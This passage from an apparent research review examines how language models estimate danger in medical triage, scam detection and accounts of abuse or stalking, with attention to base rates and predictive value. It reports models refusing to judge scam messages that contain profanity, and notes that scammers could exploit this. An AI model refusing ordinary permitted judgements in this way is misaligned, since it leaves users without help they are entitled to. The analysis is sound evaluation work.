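The physician Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, took the missed emergencies as a clear risk to patients and asked whether the model had learned enough about uncommon but serious conditions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked instead how much of the result came from the test. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used both the original wording and a version rewritten to sound like a patient, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rates were:

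| | Answer as a letter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and sorted the written answers into the four levels. Under-triage made up 50% of their judgements, and in every one of these they classed the advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Much of that advice told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the breathing got worse. Across all the vignettes, 60% of the written answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. A doctor on the phone might reasonably do the same, but a single-letter answer can't include such conditions. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to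 the emergency department.

The effect of the format was not consistent. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its 25 letter answers and all 25 of its written answers. A test that uses only one format may overstate or understate the danger.

The retest doesn't refute the original finding about ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which ran on a smaller model, and they used one of the 16 versions of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies in that version. Together, the two studies suggest that ChatGPT Health made serious mistakes on an asthma case and that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies.

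Other tests have found very different rates of under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions and reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) found that GPT-4o mini under-triaged at least 99.7% of urgent cases, often recommending self-care for a sudden severe headache. But the prompts told the model to behave as a layperson, so it may have been imitating what an untrained person would do.

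*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing judgments of personal danger. Its 112 vignettes included people at risk of suicide, of harming others and of being exploited. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of the emergencies, but 97% of all their errors were overestimates of urgency. They did worst on cases that needed attention within a week, getting 20% right. When they missed an emergency, they often recognised that the person was deteriorating but cited the absence of a standard marker such as active suicidal intent or violence. A chatbot could similarly underestimate the danger from a controlling partner who has never hit anyone.

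The chatbots were fairly good at ranking the cases by urgency, and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When the researchers shifted those lines for each chatbot, accuracy improved without more missed emergencies. The over-triage may therefore reflect a low threshold for recommending urgent care rather than base rate neglect.

### How the mix of cases changes the result

Triage studies usually include far more emergencies than a chatbot would encounter in practice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy, but 25 of the 50 vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency care. A rule that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50%.

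Such a mix also inflates the positive predictive value of an emergency recommendation. Suppose a chatbot recognises 94% of emergencies, the average in the psychiatric study, and wrongly declares an emergency in 5% of other cases, a figure invented for this example. Its emergency recommendations are right 95% of the time if half of the cases are emergencies, but only 16% of the time if one in 100 is. A developer who tuned the chatbot on the first mix could greatly overestimate how often its emergency recommendations would be right on the second.

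Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 227 questions that patients had asked online. Of the 908 responses, 97% advised consulting a professional. Two raters had judged 34% of the questions to be low urgency and 18% to be high urgency.

A referral that nearly every user receives is very weak evidence that something is wrong. Even if the models referred every high-urgency patient, they must also have referred about 96% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of a referral is at most 1.04. The wording of the referrals was more informative, because all four models gave more urgent referrals for more urgent questions. Referring nearly everyone may still be good advice when a consultation is cheap.

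### From illness to personal danger

The error rates don't transfer to abuse, stalking or fraud, since they vary several-fold even between medical tests. Models may also do better in medicine, because OpenAI built a benchmark for health advice and medical textbooks give the sensitivity of many tests, whereas nobody has measured how often harmless people ask for their partner's location.

People who ask about their health can sometimes get strong evidence that they are well. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding examination and laboratory findings to the non-urgent vignettes cut over-triage from 95% to 34%. A woman who is worried about her partner has no equivalent of a normal blood test. If models tend to recommend caution until something rules the danger out, they may stay cautious with her however many reassuring details she adds.

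Over-triage also has different consequences in medicine than in judgments about personal danger. A patient who sees a doctor unnecessarily loses time and perhaps money, and the doctor can correct the mistake. A woman who wrongly concludes that her partner is abusive may act on that belief without anyone examining the evidence. The level of caution that suits a sore throat could therefore be too high for judging whether a partner is abusive.

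The causes of the errors are more likely to carry over. Users can name a danger in their question before the evidence supports it, as in the urinary infection case, and they give incomplete accounts. Ranji describes a study by Bean and colleagues in which models gave accurate advice when given a full medical scenario, but much less accurate advice when volunteers described the scenario to them. A relationship is probably even harder to describe fully.

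The rare-disease results also suggest testing personal dangers that people write about less, which tests could easily leave out. A model may be too quick to suspect a jealous boyfriend, because people have written a great deal about jealous boyfriends, and too slow to suspect an adult daughter who has taken over her elderly father's bank account.

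## Scam detection studies

Researchers have measured more error rates for fraud than for any other personal danger. They usually show a model known scams and known legitimate messages, one at a time, and count the misses and false alarms. The two groups are often about equal in size, so that even a small collection gives a fair estimate of both error rates. But the resulting accuracy is a poor guide to how the model would perform on a real inbox, where most messages are legitimate. A larger share of its warnings would be false there than in the test, as with triage tests that contain too many emergencies.

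In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, the epidemiologist Kucharski considers an extreme case in which someone asks a language model to search each day's news for a kind of event that happens a handful of times per decade, or on about 1 in 1,000 days. Kucharski assumes that the model misses 1% of real events and reports an event on 1% of the days without one. In 100,000 days, the model would correctly report 99 of the 100 real events and invent 999 others, so about 10 in every 11 reports would be false. Someone who ignored how rare the events are might conclude that a report is 99% likely to be true.

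### From error rates to predictive value

In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) gave GPT-4 a mixture of synthetic scam messages and legitimate ones. It missed 7.3% of the scams and flagged 17.2% of the legitimate messages. When the researchers also supplied examples of confirmed scams, those rates fell to 5.8% and 3.5%.

The next table converts these rates into counts for 10,000 messages, first assuming that half are scams, then that 2% are. The 2% figure is illustrative, not an estimate for real inboxes.

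| | Scams flagged | Legitimate messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, 50% scams | 4,635 | 860 | 84% |
| GPT-4 alone, 2% scams | 185 | 1,686 | 10% |
| GPT-4 with examples, 50% scams | 4,710 | 175 | 96% |
| GPT-4 with examples, 2% scams | 188 | 343 | 35% |

Accuracy barely reflects how much less reliable scam flags become when scams are rare. GPT-4 alone would be right about 88% of the time if half the messages were scams and 83% of the time if 2% were, but the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 84% to 10%. A program that called every message legitimate would be 98% accurate at the 2% rate without ever catching a scam.

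Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) observed the same fall in practice in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. Phishing is fraud in which the sender poses as a trusted person or organisation to obtain passwords or money. On 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 safe ones, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 were right 88% to 95% of the time. With the same prompt, on a set of 20 phishing emails and 180 safe ones, only 34% to 68% of the emails they flagged were phishing. The figures for the second set are not fully reliable, because the study reports recalls (the share of phishing emails caught) such as 87.5%, which would require catching 17.5 of the 20 phishing emails.

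Another of their sets, whose figures are consistent, had nine phishing emails and 170 safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was 97% accurate on the English version, but four of the 12 emails it flagged were safe. Grok-3 flagged all nine phishing emails but also 41 safe ones, so 18% of the emails it flagged were phishing.

*PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark of phishing websites, tests detectors at base rates from 5% down to 0.05%. Every detector's precision (also called positive predictive value) fell as the base rate fell, as Bayes' rule predicts. At a base rate of 0.05%, a detector that catches 90% of phishing sites can flag no more than about one in 2,200 legitimate sites if at least half of its flags are to be correct.

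### False alarms on harmless messages

Error rates vary widely between models. For *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) collected 175,430 text-message exchanges that people had posted to Reddit forums about scams. They asked four models whether each exchange looked like a scam, phrasing the question much as a worried person might. They also tested the models on casual conversations about everyday topics.

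GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. It also refused to judge 6,149 of them (3.5%) because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. A scammer could exploit this by swearing. Mistral Fraud, a model further trained on synthetic fraud transcripts, flagged 60.2% of the harmless conversations. Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and flagging 0.5% of the harmless conversations. Lu and colleagues conclude that language models are too quick to call messages scams, but that description fits only Mistral Fraud, since the other three models mostly erred by missing scams.

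Some of GPT-5's misses may have been correct answers. Lu and colleagues counted the exchanges as scams because people had posted them to scam forums. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 1,270 posts from the "Is this a scam?" section of one of those forums. They found 716 scams, 118 clean messages and 436 that they could not classify from the text. Lu and colleagues' larger collection probably contains a higher share of scams, since many of its posters were reporting a scam rather than asking about one, but it must contain some harmless messages too.

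The low false positive rates also make the models look better than they are, because casual chat contains few of the bank alerts and delivery notices that people confuse with scams. Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026) used harder material in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*. They took real phone scams from the Korean police and built a matching set of harmless conversations, including financial consultations and simulated calls from genuine police officers. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 351 of the 1,426 harmless conversations, and GPT-4o flagged 38. Two smaller models that the researchers trained on their own data flagged four each.

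Small models may lose that advantage on messages from sources they weren't trained on. Topcuoglu and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to detect scams. The model correctly classified 59% of their own test messages but only 39% of a security company's messages. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, scored about 60% on both.

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, tested their system on harmless conversations that open like scams. The system uses several language-model agents to follow a conversation and warn the user. The researchers wrote 76 such conversations, in which, for example, a stranger texts the wrong number or a relative asks for money for an innocent reason. The system raised five false alarms (6.6%, 95% confidence interval 2.8% to 14.5%). On 150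 mostly ordinary conversations, it raised four (2.7%).

They call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for actual use. The interval alone makes that doubtful, and real conversations could be more confusing than invented ones.

The next table shows the highest share of flags that could be right if 2% of conversations were scams. It assumes that every detector catches every scam, so the true shares would be lower.

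| Detector and harmless material | Harmless cases flagged | Highest possible share of correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Fraud, casual chat | 60.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Korean conversations | 24.6% | 8% |
| Multi-agent system, scam-like conversations | 6.6% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, Korean conversations | 2.7% | 43% |
| Multi-agent system, mostly ordinary conversations | 2.7% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3, casual chat | 0.5% | 80% |
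| Small trained models, Korean conversations | 0.3% | 88% |

When scams are rare, catching more of them hardly improves the predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. If GPT-4 in the first table caught every scam instead of 92.7%, its predictive value at a 2% scam rate would rise only from 9.9% to 10.6%. Halving its false positive rate instead would raise it to 18%.

### What sets off a false alarm

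Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, looked at which harmless phone calls models mistake for fraud. They gave five models transcripts of Chinese calls and asked for a verdict after each speaker's turn. The false alarms mostly came from calls that involved identity checks, financial details or urgent decisions. In one call, a model flagged fraud when an airline agent who was helping a customer change a flight mentioned paying the change fee.

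The models' precision, the share of their flags that were correct, was at least 94% on real recordings. It was only 70% to 77% for four of the five models on synthetic calls, where the harmless conversations deliberately included suspicious words. When models saw the same kind of call as a complete transcript, precision was at least 95%, so they could evidently recognise a harmless call once they knew how it ended.

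Judging a call after every turn also gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 20 judgements had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless calls would trigger at least one. Real judgements of the same call are not independent, so the increase would probably be smaller.

Shen and colleagues then let the models answer "uncertain". On the synthetic calls, the precision of Baidu's ERNIE rose from 70% to 85%, while its recall fell from 100% to 94%. GPT-4o's precision barely changed. The option also delayed the warning in a call from a fraudster posing as a police officer, from the sixth utterance to the tenth.

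Identity checks and payments are weak evidence of a scam because genuine banks and airlines need them too. A model that treats the word "payment" as a strong sign of fraud gives that evidence too much weight, perhaps because the call resembles a typical scam. It could make this mistake even if it estimated the frequency of scam calls correctly.

In the stress test by Adnan and colleagues, two of the ten harmless wrong-number conversations set off an alarm, as did one conversation each about a family emergency, investments and gift cards. None of the conversations with recruiters, banks, marketplace buyers or customer support did, but each group had only nine or ten conversations, so these differences could be due to chance. People find such cases difficult too. When 100 participants judged 12 conversations without help, they identified 73.5% of the scams but recognised only 49.5% of the harmless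 conversations as safe, with "not sure" counted as wrong.

Models can also fail to label a safe message as safe. Topcuoglu and colleagues asked nine models to label messages "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". With a simple prompt, Llama 3 8B recognised 2% of the clean messages, GPT-4o 33% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 58%. Adding a list of common warning signs to the prompt doesn't have a predictable effect on false alarms. In the same study, it raised the share of clean messages that GPT-4 Turbo recognised from 11% to 57%, but when Hasan and colleagues tested three models on 200 emails, all three had lower precision with a list than with a bare request.

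When Hasan and colleagues translated their emails into Bangla, Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 30.6%, although the share of phishing emails stayed the same. The model either misread the translated emails or treated emails in Bangla as more likely to be phishing.

### Adding outside evidence

Chan and Chan used retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, to give GPT-4 confirmed scam messages labeled with features such as fake links and threats to lock an account. This cut the model's false positive rate by about four-fifths without increasing its misses, and the likelihood ratio of a flag rose from 5.4 to 27. The examples didn't include information about how common scams are, so retrieval must have helped by making the model better at distinguishing scams from legitimate messages.

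The experiment was preliminary, and the paper doesn't report how many messages it used. If the synthetic test scams closely resembled the retrieved examples, the improvement could be smaller for new scams. Some messages can't be classified from their wording alone. One of the labelled scams is a notice that someone has requested a password reset, with a link to cancel it, and a genuine notice could have the same wording.

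Checking who sent a message provides evidence that its wording can't. The system built by Adnan and colleagues looks up whether a phone number, link or email address belongs to the company named in the message. Without this step, the system's false positive rate on the 150 harmless conversations rose from 2.7% to 6.7%, while it caught just as many scams.

*ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) let GPT-4 choose how to check a suspicious website, including by looking at the domain's registration record, search results and social media posts. GPT-4 classified 97.2% of English-language sites correctly across four types of scam. Calculating a predictive value from that accuracy would require the separate false positive and false negative rates.

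Outside evidence can also mislead a model. When Topcuoglu and colleagues added safety ratings for the links in each message, GPT-4o's precision on scams rose from 66% to 80%, but its recall fell from 88% to 49%. GPT-4 Turbo's recall fell from 83% to about 10%. The researchers had instructed the models to call a message a scam if it had an unsafe link. The models may therefore have treated messages without a badly rated link as safe, even though a scam can contain safe links or none.

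### Messages that people choose to check

Assuming that 2% of messages are scams makes sense for a program that reads everything a person receives. People who paste a message into a chatbot have usually chosen it because it worried them, so the share of scams among pasted messages should be much higher.

The "Is this a scam?" posts support this. Of the 1,270 posts, 56% would be scams if all the unsettled ones were legitimate, and the share rises to 86% if the unsettled ones are excluded. With GPT-4's error rates from Chan and Chan, 87% of flagged posts would be scams at the lower share and 97% at the higher one.

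Those percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the legitimate messages that people ask about tend to look suspicious and would cause more false alarms. But even if GPT-4 flagged half of these legitimate messages, 71% to 92% of its flags would still be correct. The objection that most flags are false therefore largely fails for a chatbot that answers questions about individual messages.

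At such a high prevalence, false reassurance is the greater risk. With the original error rates, between 10% and 35% of the messages that GPT-4 called legitimate would be scams. If 2% of messages were scams, the figure would be about 0.2%. So a chatbot that underweights the base rate could underestimate the risk from a pasted message, as well as overestimate the risk from an ordinary one.

Reddit posts are an imperfect guide to chatbot questions. Topcuoglu and colleagues collected 4,377 posts and kept fewer than a third after removing incomplete ones. People may also post only when a message is hard to judge, but ask a chatbot about anything that looks slightly odd. A chatbot company could estimate the real share of scams by checking a random sample of the messages its users ask about.

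### Why low predictive value is not base rate neglect

None of these studies told a language model what share of the messages were scams. Hasan and colleagues changed that share, but the models saw one email at a time and could not detect the change. The drop in predictive value therefore came from the change in share, and would have happened however well the models reasoned.

A model can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still give mostly false warnings, because even a small chance of a scam can justify an easy precaution. If it warned users about messages that each had a 10% chance of being scams, about nine out of ten warnings would be false. The model would have neglected the base rate only if it had estimated the chance at far above 10%.

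A test in which half of the messages are scams can't detect base rate neglect. The prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, and a model that uses only the message's content still gets the right answer. The same model could be badly wrong about messages in a typical inbox, where scams are rarer.

In Kucharski's example, a person wrongly takes a 1% error rate to mean that a report is 99% likely to be true. A developer could make the same mistake by advertising a detector's accuracy as the chance that a warning is correct. A model would make it by telling a user that a message is 99% likely to be a scam because the detector that flagged it is 99% accurate.

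A direct test would adapt the engineers and lawyers design. The tester would show a model the same message in two separate conversations and ask for the probability that it is a scam. The model would be told that the message was picked at random from 1,000 messages, of which 500 were scams in one conversation and 20 in the other. The odds in the two answers should differ by a factor of 49, however suspicious the message is. If the model answers 84% in the first case, it should answer about 10% in the second.

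## Controlled tests on accounts of abuse and stalking

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the stated prevalence of abuse or stalking and keeps the account the same. The closest experiment keeps the account but changes the genders of the people in it. Other studies test whether models recognise abuse, give safe advice, and see connections between events that may be coincidental.

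### The same account with the genders changed

Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, took 475 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum, each about two people, with a clearly identifiable victim and perpetrator. They rewrote each post to cover all four combinations of genders and gave the resulting 1,900 texts to Grok 3, Gemini 3, Llama 4 and an OpenAI model that the study names inconsistently.

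The models filled in a questionnaire about each text, answering whether the relationship was romantic, whether the post was about cheating, whether it described intimate partner violence, and whether the perpetrator seemed to intend to exert power and control. They also marked which kinds of unhealthy behaviour were present, such as physical, emotional or financial. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" to the question about violence.

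| | Female victim, male perpetrator | Male victim, female perpetrator | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI model | 16.2% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 40.1% | 36.3% |

Reversing the genders in a mixed couple lowered Llama's rate by only half a point (about two posts), Grok's by 3.4 points and the OpenAI model's by 4.0. Prama and colleagues highlight a larger drop of 9.5 points for Llama, but that compares two women with a male victim and a female perpetrator. The reversal did have a large effect on Llama's judgments of intent. Llama identified an intent to control in 31.9% of posts with a female victim and a male perpetrator, but in 21.7% when the genders were reversed.

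A regression that allowed for differences between posts found a more consistent pattern. When the victim was a man, all four models were less likely to report violence if the perpetrator was a woman. Gemini's figures for posts about two women and posts about two men are identical on all ten outcomes, which suggests an error in the data.

Rates of reported violence varied much more between models than between the genders of the people in the posts. When both people were women, Llama reported violence in 40% of posts and the OpenAI model in 15%. The published prompt doesn't define intimate partner violence, so the models may have applied different definitions. It also refers to one of the two people as "the perpetrator", which could have raised the rates in every version.

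No experts labelled the posts, so nobody can tell which model was most accurate. The OpenAI model's four-point gap could mean it missed some abuse of men or wrongly classified some men as abusive.

### Is gender evidence or a source of bias?

Prama and colleagues conclude that models apply a double standard, in which a man abused by a female partner may need stronger evidence to be recognised as a victim. A Bayesian could reply that a lower base rate requires stronger evidence. Based on the CDC's past-year rates of 5.2% for women and 2.3% for men, the prior odds are about 2.3 times as high for a woman.

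Suppose a woman and a man each describe a partner who checks their phone, sulks and asks for their location. The table shows the probability of violence or stalking for accounts of different strengths, using the CDC rates as priors. The last column instead uses the average of the two rates, 3.75%, for everyone.

| Likelihood ratio of the account | Woman | Man | Anyone, ignoring gender |
|---|---|---|---|
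| 8 | 30% | 16% | 24% |
| 50 | 73% | 54% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 96% | 97% |

Gender matters most when the account is ambiguous. When the evidence is very strong, a model that uses gender correctly will rate a man's account almost as likely to be true as a woman's. A model that still required far more evidence from the man would be biased even by Bayesian standards.

For an account with a likelihood ratio of 8, a model that ignores gender gives both the woman and the man a probability of 24%. If the CDC rates apply, that is too low for the woman and too high for the man, but the model treats identical accounts the same way. Whether or not the model considers gender, its estimates would justify suggesting a helpline to both people if the threshold for doing so is 2%.

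When a step has a threshold of 20%, a model that uses gender would recommend it to the woman but not to the man. Of every 100 men who gave this account, 16 would be in danger and none would get the advice. A model that ignores gender would recommend the step to all 100 men, 84 of whom would not need it. Someone can accept this arithmetic and still think it unfair that abused men should miss out on the advice because they are a minority.

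The Bayesian argument is a weak defence of the models in this study, because the question was whether the post *described* violence, and changing the genders doesn't change what a post describes. A base rate helps with facts that the text leaves open, such as whether the partner has been violent on other occasions.

The population rates may also be wrong for people who post on Reddit. Prama and colleagues cite research showing that expectations about masculinity discourage abused men from seeking help, which would lower the share of victims among male posters. But men in harmless relationships may be even less likely to post, which would raise that share. Before the rewriting, the sample contained 228 posts with a female victim and a male perpetrator and 202 with the reverse. These counts are much closer to equal than the CDC rates, although the selection rules may have affected the balance.

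Grok's answers don't fit the CDC rates either. Its rate was about 20% when the perpetrator was a man and about 16% when the perpetrator was a woman, regardless of the victim's gender. The CDC rates differ by the victim's gender, so they can't justify this pattern, though perpetration rates might.

A model's sensitivity to demographics also doesn't necessarily follow real rates. In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) had models answer conflict scenarios as people of different ages, races and places, and the differences in their answers often contradicted criminology. Models can also be inconsistent about gender statistics. In Vitali and Banaji's study, models used these statistics and then condemned a person who did the same.

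Stating the rates in the prompt would help settle the dispute. Half of the prompts could say that partner violence is equally common among the men and women in the group, and the other half that it is twice as common among the women. The model would then estimate the probability of violence that the account doesn't mention. If its estimates for men and women still differed when the stated rates were equal, only a difference in how strong the account is as evidence for each sex could justify the gap.

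### Missed abuse and unsafe advice

Several studies have found that language models also miss abuse or handle it badly. If their main fault were neglecting low base rates, they should mostly see too much danger.

In the audit by Chang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always refused to write the woman's apology to her boyfriend about location sharing. Among the other five systems, DeepSeek V4 Flash declined in 84% of English replies and 2% of Chinese ones, and Qwen 3.6 Flash declined in 96% of English replies and 25% of Chinese ones. These five systems endorsed the woman's self-blame or presented the surveillance as devotion in 49% of replies in both Hindi and Chinese, and 10% in English. That measure is less certain than the others because human coders did not separately validate it.

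In Hindi, the boyfriend's stated reason also affected how often the five systems called his behaviour controlling. They did so in 83% of replies when he said he wanted to protect her, 53% when he mentioned only love, and 40% when a previous girlfriend had cheated on him. In English, the reason made no reliable difference. A past betrayal may be evidence that he is insecure rather than dangerous, so it could reasonably lower an estimate of future violence. But his demand is the same in each case, and there is no obvious reason why the excuse should count for more in Hindi.

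Base rates don't easily explain the differences between languages. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that Arabic-, Hindi- and Chinese-speaking societies are more tolerant of control by a partner. If a model used the language to guess where the woman lived, greater tolerance would be little reason to estimate that control was rarer there.

A second evaluation covered technology-facilitated abuse, in which someone uses phones, accounts or tracking devices to monitor, harass or control another person. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions from research on survivors and from online forums, then put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts compared 268 answers with guidance from survivor support organisations and judged 86% inaccurate,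 incomplete or unsafe in some respect.

The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. Many were unsafe because they left out a warning. In 80 cases, the model did not mention that a change such as cutting off an abuser's access could lead the abuser to escalate. The models tested were older and lacked extended reasoning, so newer ones may do better.

The prompt for GPT-4o and Claude described the user as a victim of partner abuse, so the evaluation did not test whether the models could recognise abuse. The prompt did not establish whether the user's phone contained spyware, and the models made errors that could lead to both false alarms and missed spyware. Ten answers listed static on calls, odd texts or pop-ups as signs of spyware, although Prakash and colleagues had not found these signs reliable in their work with survivors. If phones without spyware show these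 signs about as often as phones with it, the signs have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a user with a bad connection could wrongly conclude that a partner was spying. In 21 cases, the models failed to mention a more useful sign, which is that the abuser knows an unusual amount about what the person does on the phone.

Users may not notice such mistakes. When 114 survivors rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how hard it would be to follow, their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that the experts considered perfect and the rest. But only 22 answers were rated perfect, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

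*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) put 50 questions from posts on Reddit's stalking forum to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the survivor chatbots Ruth and HopeChat. Of the 250 answers, 49 (19.6%) contained damaging guidance, such as telling users to unblock an abuser to recover messages without considering the risks of renewed contact. The coders treated every user as a victim, so this study also provides little evidence about false alarms.

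One answer shows how a model can be too sceptical. When a user asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude first suggested that feeling watched might reflect a mental-health condition, and only then addressed the user's safety. Tabassum and colleagues count this as bias. A model that raises illness first, when nothing in the question suggests it, may be assigning it too high a prior probability. Illness is still a possible explanation, and records of chatbot conversations include users who feared persecution.

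Models can also recognise warning signs and still give cautious advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four small models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 Reddit relationship posts. The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flag" about as often as the commenters did. Van Nuenen measured how strongly each group favoured leaving by counting words such as "leave" and "divorce" as a share of all words about leaving or staying. The share was 58% for commenters and between 20% and 40% for the models.

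The gap was wider on 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving. On these posts, 87% of the top comments advised leaving, compared with 34% to 57% of the models' responses. In another case, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation and couples counselling.

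Nobody asked the models for a probability, so these results don't show that they rated abuse as improbable. Their cautious answers may reflect a high threshold for telling a stranger to end a relationship. Models aren't always this cautious. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a group of real conversations in which an assistant heard only one side and repeatedly confirmed that users' spouses were abusive, with phrases such as "textbook abuse".

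### Coincidences and repeated encounters

People who suspect stalking often want to know whether a series of events is a coincidence. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and 100 people on two scenarios about possible coincidences. In the first, you are due for a promotion. The day before you meet your superiors, you notice a jump in emails between your boss and the coworker who sits next to you, and then you don't get the promotion. In the second, you own stock in one of three local construction companies. The families of all three owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, all three companies later raise their prices sharply, and you make a lot of money.

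Participants rated how likely the events were to be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 labelled "uncertain". Across the two scenarios, people averaged 4.3 and the models averaged 5.4. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.2 and Llama 4 Scout 6.5, both above the point labelled "very likely".

The models did respond to better evidence. Mai and colleagues gave four of them a version in which the timing counted against a connection, for instance because the promotion decision came before the emails, and the average ratings fell to about 2.6. The ratings rose to between 6.6 and 7.0 when there was direct evidence of a connection, such as records showing that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee.

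Whether the original ratings were too high is less clear. Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the rating that the evidence supports, but price-fixing is a reasonable suspicion when three competitors' families meet and all three companies then raise their prices. The promotion scenario gives less reason for suspicion, since a boss and an employee have many reasons to exchange emails. The published averages combine the two scenarios, so they don't show which one produced the high ratings. Neither scenario includes how often such events happen by chance.

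The promotion scenario is the closer of the two to stalking because it invites the suspicion that a colleague has secretly acted against you. But it involves a single coincidence, and the question is whether two events are connected. Someone who reports repeated encounters is asking about another person's intentions, and the answer depends heavily on how often the two people would meet anyway.

Suppose a woman has met the same colleague at her gym three times this month. Before the meetings, the probability that he was stalking her was 1%, and a stalker would have a 90% chance of producing three such meetings. If he belongs to the gym, the chance of three innocent meetings might be 30%. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the posterior probability is about 3%. If he has no ordinary reason to be there, the chance might be 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90 and a posterior of 48%. (All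 of these figures are invented.)

The same three meetings can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on a fact she might not think to mention. The models in Mai and colleagues' study used such facts when the scenario supplied them, but the study did not test whether the models would ask for them. Asking matters more in a conversation with a worried user.

### Why true labels are hard to obtain

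To measure how often models are wrong about abuse or stalking, a researcher needs accounts where the truth is known. An investigator can often check who sent a suspicious email, but a Reddit post about a partner is usually anonymous, and the partner can't give their side.

Experts can judge whether the behaviour in a post meets a definition of abuse, but they can't verify that it happened, and they don't always agree about the text. When two researchers on Tabassum and colleagues' team judged whether posts concerned technology-facilitated abuse, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether chatbot answers took proper account of risks such as escalation was only 0.27 by one measure, but 0.71 by another that is less sensitive to how common each label is.

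Votes from a large community are easier to collect but may contain the error a test is meant to detect. In van Nuenen's data, controlling behaviour was the topic of 28% of the posts on which commenters most agreed about leaving, but only 8% of all posts. Van Nuenen argues that the community is most certain when a post fits a familiar script, not necessarily when the situation is most severe. That is close to representativeness, so a test that used the votes as its answer key could reward a model for judging by resemblance.

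Police and court records would provide firmer evidence for some cases, but many victims never report what happened, and a dropped case doesn't prove that the accused person was harmless. Harmless relationships are even harder to label, because they are rarely investigated. Without confirmed harmless cases, a researcher can't measure the false positive rate.

Researchers could follow people over time to see which partners later became violent. But a woman who leaves after reading a chatbot's advice may prevent the violence that would have confirmed her fears, so researchers would also have to record what she did. They could instead write fictional accounts and decide which partners are dangerous, but they would then also be deciding how often harmless partners behave in alarming ways.

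A test of base rate neglect can avoid most of these problems, because the tester doesn't need to know whether any particular account is true. As in the test suggested for scam messages, the tester could show a model the same ambiguous account in two separate conversations. Each time, the tester would say that the account was picked at random from 1,000 that investigators had followed up, but would say that they had confirmed stalking in 500 of them in the first conversation and in 50 in the second. The odds implied by the model's two answers should then differ by a factor of 19, so a model that answers 90% in the first conversation should answer about 32% in the second.

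## Conversations with users who feel threatened

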